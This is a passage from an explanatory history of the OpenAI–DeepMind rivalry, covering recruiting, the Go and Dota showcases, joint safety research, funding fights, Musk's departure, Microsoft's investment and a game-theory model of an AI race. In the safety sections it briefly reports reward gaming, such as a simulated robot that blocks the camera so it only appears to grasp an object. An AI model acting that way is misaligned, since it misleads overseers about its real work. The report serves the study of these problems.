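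High pay did not always keep people for long. Goodfellow returned to Google in 2017, about a year after he joined OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, left that year for Tesla, which was run by OpenAI's co-chairman, Musk. Abbeel left to start a robotics company, and Diederik Kingma, another founding researcher, joined Google in 2018. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp" (compensation). Sutskever stayed until May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, even though OpenAI paid him only $175,000 in 2018, less than a tenth of his total pay in his first year.

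OpenAI had less success recruiting DeepMind's own staff. Brockman named Goodfellow and DeepMind's Alex Graves as the two best scientists OpenAI did not yet have, but dismissed Graves as "a DeepMind loyalist."

### Games as showcases

Both labs used games to show the public what their methods could do. A game has clear rules and a score, a program can play it millions of times, and anyone can understand what it means to beat a champion.

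DeepMind had the first major success. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. The first network was trained on games between strong human players and then on games against itself. The program searched ahead through the promising moves and chose the one that led to the best results.

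AlphaGo can't have been a response to OpenAI. DeepMind started the project in about 2014, and the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, two months before OpenAI launched. If DeepMind had a competitor in mind, it was more likely Facebook, which was also building a Go program. Zuckerberg wrote publicly about Facebook's progress just before DeepMind published the Fan Hui result in January 2016.

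The effect on OpenAI was much clearer. On February 19, three weeks after that publication, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI needed "something significant" within six to nine months "to show that we are for real," according to emails OpenAI published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk thought it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Sutskever replied that OpenAI's people were good enough to produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-changing result would take longer and be riskier.

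OpenAI responded by working on Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Its programs learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), so their opponents improved as they did. In July 2017 Brockman and Musk discussed how to present the work. Brockman had thought of announcing a victory in advance and letting the public play the program at The International, the game's world championship. Musk suggested a match against the best player on the winning team.

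On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's Dota program beat Danil Ishutin, a famous professional known as Dendi, on stage at the championship. Musk then wrote on Twitter that Dota was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go, a comparison that could only refer to DeepMind and older chess programs. The comparison was generous to OpenAI, because its program played a one-against-one version with a single character, which is much simpler than the full game. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that people could beat the program by playing strangely. He reported that his team had solved this problem, but visitors at the event soon found other ways to beat it.

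The full five-player game took longer. OpenAI's program lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. That match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, although Altman had told Musk the previous December that he planned a final with no restrictions.

DeepMind chose StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see most of what their opponent is doing. It announced the project in November 2016, about when OpenAI began working on Dota. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches shown in January 2019. There is no good evidence that either lab picked its game because of the other, though the timing looks like a race. Hassabis was already discussing StarCraft with reporters in March 2016. OpenAI chose Dota from a list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch because it ran on Linux and let programs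 connect to it.

OpenAI measured its results against DeepMind's. Defending the lab to Musk in January 2018, Brockman wrote that five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota player. The comparison flattered OpenAI, because AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beaten the strongest existing programs at all three. Musk was not persuaded, and that December, after reading a newspaper article about AlphaZero, he told Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant without dramatic change. A few days later he wrote that it would "only get further behind," according to PC Gamer.

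The labs also released rival platforms for other researchers. In April 2016 OpenAI published Gym, free software that gave many games and simulated robots the same interface, so researchers could test one method on many tasks and compare their scores fairly. A program sent an action and got back what it could see and its reward. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which let programs use ordinary games and websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Within days DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles.

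With the two December releases, the labs may have been competing for researchers' loyalty, since people who learned one lab's tools might prefer to work there. A simpler explanation is that NIPS was about to begin, and both labs wanted to show new work while the field was paying attention. The tools were free, and each lab could use the other's.

### Shared methods

The labs had people in common as well as tools. Sutskever co-authored DeepMind's January 2016 AlphaGo paper because he had worked on the project at Google. By the time the paper appeared, he was leading research at OpenAI.

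In July 2017 he reported to Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" in its parkour work, in which simulated figures learned to run, jump and climb over obstacles. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization, which Schulman and his colleagues had developed and made public. It limits how much a program's behavior can change in one round of training, so that a misleading batch of experience does not ruin what the program has already learned. OpenAI later used a much larger version of the same method to train its five-player Dota program.

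Publishing also helped both labs recruit, but OpenAI was losing interest in papers. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the lab did not encourage its staff to write them, although he still wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example."

Hassabis objected to OpenAI's openness. In a January 2016 email, he warned Musk about open-sourcing AI and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous." An unredacted copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that he sent it.

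Hassabis had an interest in the matter, because openness was helping OpenAI recruit, and it had hired Sutskever away from Google three weeks earlier. But DeepMind also stood to gain from free access to OpenAI's discoveries, and Sutskever had not disputed the safety argument in the email. No published email shows that anyone replied to Hassabis, so a disagreement about safety that the two labs could have discussed seems to have stayed inside OpenAI.

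### Joint work on safety

Below the leadership level, researchers from the two companies did discuss safety. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to turn general worries about AI into problems that people could study with existing systems, and they used a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid damage. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning, or behave badly in a factory because it had trained in an office. Its owner also would not have time to check everything it did.

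"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is good evidence that Google and OpenAI cooperated, but DeepMind had no part in the paper. The paper also contributed to the competition for staff, as Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI soon afterwards and Olah followed later.

DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017. Paul Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI wrote it with colleagues including Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They addressed a basic problem with programs that learn from rewards. A game provides a score, but for most useful tasks nobody can write a formula for good behavior, and a program may exploit any mistake in an attempted formula.

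The researchers had people compare behavior instead. A person watched two short video clips of the program, *A* and *B*, and picked the better one. From many such choices a neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment of behavior. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the network assumed that a person would prefer *A* with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

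When the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and when *A* scores one point more, it is about 73%. Training adjusted the network to make the choices people had made as likely as possible. The program then learned to earn the predicted reward, and people compared new clips as its behavior changed.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method also worked on several Atari games without access to the score. An important weakness was that the program learned to do what looked right to the people watching. One simulated robot put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

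This was real cooperation on a central safety problem, and one of DeepMind's founders took part. It also shows how hard it is to separate safety research from competition, because a method that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train its language models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a success, though neither company could have known this in 2017.

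### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

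The promise is unusual because companies rarely say when they would help a rival win, and it addresses the danger that both labs' founders said they feared. But OpenAI alone would decide whether another project shared its values and how close it was to success. DeepMind was the obvious candidate, yet only seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship." People who believed this seem very unlikely to have judged DeepMind a suitable project to assist.

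The Charter also gave OpenAI a principled reason to keep up with DeepMind until the point at which it had promised to stop competing. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, as Sutskever had suggested in 2016.

Privately, at least one person at OpenAI described the situation much more like a race. PC Gamer quotes an undated note from the court files: "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first." The article attributes it to Altman, but this is uncertain. "Brain" almost certainly means Google Brain, and a remark that Musk had now "given" OpenAI to the writer's group suggests the note was written around the time Musk left. The Charter allowed OpenAI to try to be first, so the note does not contradict it, but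 it suggests that the writer did not have assisting someone else in mind.

OpenAI never had to honor the promise in these years because nobody was close to AGI. DeepMind made no similar public commitment to OpenAI.

### Did the rivalry make either lab less careful?

None of the published emails shows either lab dropping a safety measure because of the other. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race." In the same email he asked for more work on controlling AI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He was trying to keep Musk's support, but he could have done that without bringing up safety, since Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI was falling behind Google.

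OpenAI also showed some caution, holding back its most impressive language model for nine months despite having a larger rival. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could write convincing paragraphs of text, but at first released only a small version in case people used the full one to produce misinformation. It released the full version that November. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and the decision was a way to get publicity.

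This is weak evidence that competition was harmless. Programs that played Go or Dota posed little danger, so neither lab had many precautions to skip. A lab risks losing its lead by being cautious when its system might be dangerous and a competitor is close behind, but the two labs had hardly faced that situation by 2019.

OpenAI's leaders may also have underestimated the need to move cautiously because they expected to solve safety problems soon. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that fool a neural network, and they still fool networks today. Six months later, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes," within three years.

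A lab can also neglect safety by giving it too few people or too little computing time. OpenAI's tax returns and DeepMind's accounts do not list safety spending separately, so they don't show whether safety's share of spending rose or fell as the rivalry grew. Little of DeepMind's internal correspondence from these years is public, so any evidence that its managers hurried a project or cut back a safety team because of OpenAI is probably in emails that no court has released.

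The most direct proposal to slow anyone down targeted only DeepMind. On February 16, 2018, days before Musk left OpenAI's board, Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab, wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down." She thought Musk underestimated his influence over Hassabis and felt it would be irresponsible not to try. Musk suggested they talk by phone and doubted he could slow Hassabis down "in a meaningful way."

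## Why did OpenAI turn from donors to investors?

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computers, far more than donors were giving. They spent the next two years working out where the money could come from and how much control to give up for it. In March 2019 they announced a company that could take investors' money, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

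### The argument about compute

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers still lacked key ideas and that top people produced them. He thought large computer clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In an update that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a lab needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before to be competitive. OpenAI's work on Dota was one reason. Each experiment on the simple one-against-one game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

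Sutskever explained his reasoning in an email on July 12. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from neural networks that took 7 to 10 days to train. He thought this was mainly because of how people work. If an experiment takes much longer, researchers can't keep all the details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger network. Experiments therefore stay about the same length, and the speed of a lab's computers determines how much the lab can discover.

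OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, and Sutskever wanted 5,000. 5,000 GPUs can do 1.2 million hours of computing in ten days. An experiment that needed that much computing would take 83 days on 600 GPUs, even if they shared the work perfectly. By Sutskever's rule, OpenAI was unlikely to make any discovery that depended on an experiment of that size.

He compared AI research to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He granted that important ideas were still missing, such as how a system could use what it learned in one task to do another, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware. He also expected the hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. On his most optimistic schedule, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025.

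The 7-to-10-day rule did not fully support the conclusion Sutskever drew from it. It described how researchers had worked with the computers they had, not whether longer experiments could succeed. Labs later made major advances with language models that took months to train. Sutskever was right that much larger experiments would bring much better results, but he was too optimistic about the timing, and thought robotics "should be completely solved" by 2020.

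The 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Together, that was about half of OpenAI's 2017 donations, so donors could conceivably have paid for them. But Sutskever wanted hardware spending to grow exponentially, and he thought AGI might take almost $10 billion worth of hardware, or 75 times everything donors gave the nonprofit through 2021.

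OpenAI first tried to get more compute from Microsoft at a discount. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips for the Dota project, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Altman followed up in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI." Microsoft rejected the deal after Jason Zander, one of its executives, told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter." OpenAI rented the computers from Google instead.

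By the end of August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data center they needed would cost that much alone. Zilis told Musk that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

### The dispute over control

Musk agreed that OpenAI might have to change. On July 13 he told Brockman and Sutskever that a nonprofit had definitely been the right structure early on but might not be anymore. They had been discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and Sutskever thought exclusive access to its chips would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.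 When OpenAI's program won at Dota on August 11, Musk called the victory "the triggering event" for the next step.

The founders then had to settle who would own and run the company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold most of its shares. On September 4 Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Altman later testified that Musk had wanted 90% early on, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and thought his share should reflect that.

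On September 13 Musk proposed a board on which his investment round would fill four seats and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." OpenAI's summary of the email leaves out the second half of that sentence. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, which would reduce his four seats from a majority to a third or a quarter. But his rules required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so any two directors, including two of Musk's own, could stop the board from growing. He could therefore have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

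Altman testified that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the company's early days. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children." Both claims come from Musk's opponents, but Musk's written rules for the board also did not guarantee that he would give up control.

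The founders came close to a deal anyway. On September 15 Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They wrote that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," while OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They did not believe he would give up control once the company was close to success. As an example, they said he insisted on being chief executive so everyone would know he was in charge, though he said he hated the job.

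They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also criticized themselves for letting the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup."

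OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk stopped his quarterly donations in the middle of the talks and used the promise of money to bully the other founders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk testified that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted to own as much of the company as possible, according to Bloomberg.

The emails partly support both accounts. Brockman and Sutskever backed out of terms they had nearly accepted, and they admitted thinking about money. But they also offered to give up their shares if working with Musk required it, so greed is an unlikely reason for their refusal. Musk's email reads like the announcement of a new decision, so he probably stopped his donations when the talks collapsed, though he may have held back an earlier payment without saying so. He then used the money as leverage. In October, Zilis told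 Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for some time or recruit OpenAI's staff, but they never agreed.

Musk also told the court that a for-profit company could help the nonprofit but "can't become the main thing," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what he said in a September 2017 call, which was only that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form" beside the company he planned to control.

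### Donations, tokens or Tesla

On November 6, 2017, Brockman ranked the options in his journal. His first choice was a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure, and his second was a nonprofit with plenty of funding. If neither worked, he and Sutskever would quit and start something of their own.

In September the founders disagreed about how much donors would give. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, but Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman also told Zilis that Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm promise.

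Musk was more pessimistic. According to the journal, which OpenAI published in part, he complained that he had tried hard to persuade Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion. Brockman reported in January that people who believed AGI was possible within ten years had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

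OpenAI also considered raising money through an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of digital tokens. Zilis's notes suggest that the tokens might have served as advance payment for compute. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to an ICO that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told the founders they had solved their long-term funding problem. On January 21 Altman warned him that some of the lab's safety researchers were concerned about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan because he expected it to cause "a massive loss of credibility." Brockman replied that the founders had been coming to the same view.

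Musk preferred to merge OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, argued for the merger in an email to Musk on January 31. He wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete with Google, which had its own chips and software and, by his estimate, produced about a third of all AI research. He thought better algorithms would not close the gap because the basic ones had changed little since the 1990s and anyone could copy a published improvement.

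Karpathy also saw problems with turning OpenAI into an ordinary company. Its researchers would have to spend years building a product, and investors might push them in the wrong direction. Tesla, by contrast, already had cars with computers and a constant internet connection. If OpenAI helped it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, Tesla could sell far more vehicles and use the revenue to pay for AI research. Karpathy could see no other way to reach lasting "Google-scale capital within a decade."

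He was right about the size of the gap, but he ran AI work at Tesla, and his plan would have given the company OpenAI's researchers. The plan also depended on a forecast that Tesla would have cars that could drive without supervision by 2021, which did not happen. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right," although he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of counterbalancing Google.

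OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had also pointed out in September that Tesla had a duty to earn money for its shareholders, which was not OpenAI's mission. In November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would rather keep OpenAI a nonprofit than join Tesla.

### Musk's departure

Hours before he received Karpathy's email about Tesla, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He said he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing if they did not fix things. On February 20, 2018, he held a farewell meeting with the staff. He told them to pursue their plan to raise billions and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla.

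Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, according to Quartz (2026), while Musk testified that he had lost trust in its leaders. Musk's January email contains both complaints. He might have stayed if he had won control in September, since he then thought the lab was worth running.

By that point Brockman and Sutskever had thought about getting rid of Musk. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote in his journal in November. In the same entry he wrote that it would be a lie to promise Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then start a for-profit three months later, and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt." Musk's lawyers used these lines as evidence of a secret plan. OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms, and the surrounding text supports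 this reading. But in an email on January 31, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit." He mentioned that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure, but not that he himself had preferred a company in November.

Musk's departure made fundraising harder. Altman testified that people wondered what it would mean for OpenAI's funding and whether Musk might "take a vengeance on us."

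In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money to last about two years even if it grew aggressively. He must have been counting on money the nonprofit did not yet have, because it had almost no reserves left. Nine days later Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its resources and execution changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the lab needed "billions per year immediately."

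Nobody can test Musk's 2018 estimate that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources, because OpenAI did get more resources. But the billions of dollars a year he thought necessary was too high. Microsoft committed up to $3 billion between July 2019 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is less than $1 billion a year.

### The capped-profit company

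By March 2018 Altman had dropped the token sale and was planning to let four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. He believed they would do it just to get access to OpenAI's technology. That month Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about the plans for a commercial arm and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers in an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back." Zilis told Musk, the biggest donor, about the capped investment in March and again in April.

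OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The partnership helped with recruiting as well as fundraising, because the lab could now offer employees a stake.

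The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The table extends TechCrunch's example of a $10 million investment to other outcomes.

| Total return on a $10 million investment | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

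The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. Google paid less than ten times what investors had put into DeepMind, so a cap of 100 times their investment would not have reduced what those investors received as a group. But OpenAI's founders thought AGI could be worth far more than any existing company, and in that case most of the gain would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's control was a more immediate safeguard. Investors had to agree that OpenAI's Charter came before their profits. Only a minority of the board could own stakes in the company, and directors with stakes could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI reserved the right to change these arrangements, and in December 2024 it announced it would give up the capped-profit structure.

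The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says it offered Musk shares several times and he declined.

### Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft (2019) announced its investment on July 22. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of the money would return to it as payment for computing. It also became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but this would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI was free to refuse any license that went against its mission.

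Microsoft had refused OpenAI's much smaller request two years earlier. In early 2018 Scott had complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." He explained why he changed his mind in a June 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, now a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). He had dismissed the AI labs while they were competing to build game-playing systems, but he began to worry when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

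His main example was BERT, a Google model that learned to interpret text. Microsoft knew BERT's design but needed about six months to train its own version because its computing systems were not good enough. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and work on bigger models. Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried," and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

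Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's AI investment, but Nadella seems to have favored the deal already. He forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this." Gates had doubts and preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. The email is still strong evidence of a race, because Scott cited Google's lead as a reason to spend $1 billion.

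The deal gave Microsoft considerable power over OpenAI. Microsoft supplied 85% of the money from limited partners, which implies that the others had put in about $176 million in total. Major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed approval from partners who had contributed more than half of the total, so Microsoft could block them. OpenAI's leaders agreed to this less than two years after refusing to let Musk control the lab. Microsoft got less power than Musk had wanted, because its veto let it stop certain changes but not choose the chief executive or direct the research.

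Microsoft's return had a cap too, at a level the companies did not disclose. Hood thought the cap was hardly a constraint, because it was "larger than 90% of public companies." She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded.

### Did OpenAI need investors?

Rivalry with Google was one of the reasons OpenAI sought investors. OpenAI had set out to beat Google to AGI more than three years before it announced any investors, so their capital did not start the rivalry. On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP. In it, OpenAI attributed its need to expand faster than planned to "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field" and admitted that it had not been able to raise many billions as a nonprofit. OpenAI left both statements out of the published version and wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most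 computing power.

OpenAI needed investors' money less urgently than Musk's warnings suggested. In November 2017 Brockman estimated that it needed at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." OpenAI received only a third of that in donations in 2018, yet it built a team of five AI Dota players that year and announced GPT-2 the following February, five months before Microsoft invested. Donations kept OpenAI competitive for about three years. Its leaders wanted investors mainly to fund the much larger experiments they expected to need next.

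They could also have sought that money from Musk or Tesla, but turned both down because of the control that came with it. Their emails and notes do not mention anyone willing to donate billions.

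## What drove the rivalry: beliefs, ambition or money?

OpenAI's rivalry with Google began before OpenAI had investors, so something other than the hope of a financial return must have started it. Participants and writers who have studied the period point to several causes: the belief that whoever built AGI first would gain decisive power, the ambitions and grudges of a few founders, the shortage of researchers, and the wealth behind both labs. These causes could easily have worked together, but one way to distinguish them is to compare what each would have led people to do with what they did.

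### The belief in a single winner

If the first AGI can outthink every competitor, the lab that owns it might gain more power than any company or government has ever had, and the lab that finishes second might get nothing. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry even without a product to sell.

Musk's emails suggest that he believed it. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." In December 2018 he told Sutskever and Brockman that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name is redacted in the published copy, probably Hassabis. Sutskever had argued similarly in July 2017 that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under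 which AGI is born."

Hassabis also wanted a single project, but under his own control. He hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers in one team, a plan sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's DeepMind history. For those who shared this hope, Mallaby writes, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall." Altman had compared his own lab to the Manhattan Project in May 2015. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has similarly said that Hassabis planned to build AGI with Google's resources and that OpenAI began as a counterweight, according to Windows Central.

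This belief explains why Musk and Altman built a lab to oppose DeepMind, which sold almost nothing to the public and so threatened no business that either man owned. It also explains why they chose to give money away rather than invest it.

But the founders did not always act as if they believed it. Musk thought AI might be a disaster for humanity, yet he gave OpenAI only $38 million, a tiny part of his fortune. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI's two technical leaders, admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success," because it had seemed "so hubristic." They compared themselves to AI experts who ignored safety because they didn't really expect to build AGI. If the two men had thought so little about who would control AGI 21 months after they announced the lab, the belief can't have guided all their decisions. It seems to have grown stronger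 later. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's rapid progress at Dota had made some people there worry that AGI was closer than they had thought.

The belief may also be wrong. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, expects several developers to have powerful AI, "if we survive." He explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, that he sees little in the technology that would let one lab keep the others out. This is a better argument against racing than against the belief as a cause, because people can act on a mistaken belief.

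### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model how a contest with a single winner could make AI developers careless. They finished the paper three months before Google bought DeepMind.

Suppose two teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and both know the leader is more capable by an amount *D*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

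A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe AI built by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, but considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now suppose the leader has chosen safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is also what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI will be safe with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader if

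$$s - D \le (1 - e)\,s$$

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, so it chooses

$$s = \frac{D}{e}$$

or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 when enmity is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. The table shows the resulting chance of a disaster for several gaps and levels of enmity.

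| Gap between the teams | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In the middle row, only the teams' dislike of the other winning changes, and the risk rises from zero to 80%. Hostility alone can therefore cause a dangerous race. The model has no term for money, which can matter only by changing the gap. If enmity is 0.5 and donations help the follower cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk rises from 60% to 80%. If the leader's parent company instead spends enough to widen the gap to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. If both teams get richer and the gap stays the same, the risk does not change.

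On this reasoning, OpenAI's founders were making the world less safe by trying to catch up with Google. They would probably have answered that even a safe AGI would be a terrible outcome if Google controlled it. That implies their enmity was close to 1, which is the most dangerous column in the table.

The model fits the years from 2014 to 2018 poorly, mainly because nobody knew the gap. Sutskever could estimate how many chips Google had, but not how many AGI would need. Armstrong and colleagues noted that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is, which leaves them effectively ignorant of their own capabilities.

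They worked out a separate version for that situation. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, but no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, so they all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

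$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

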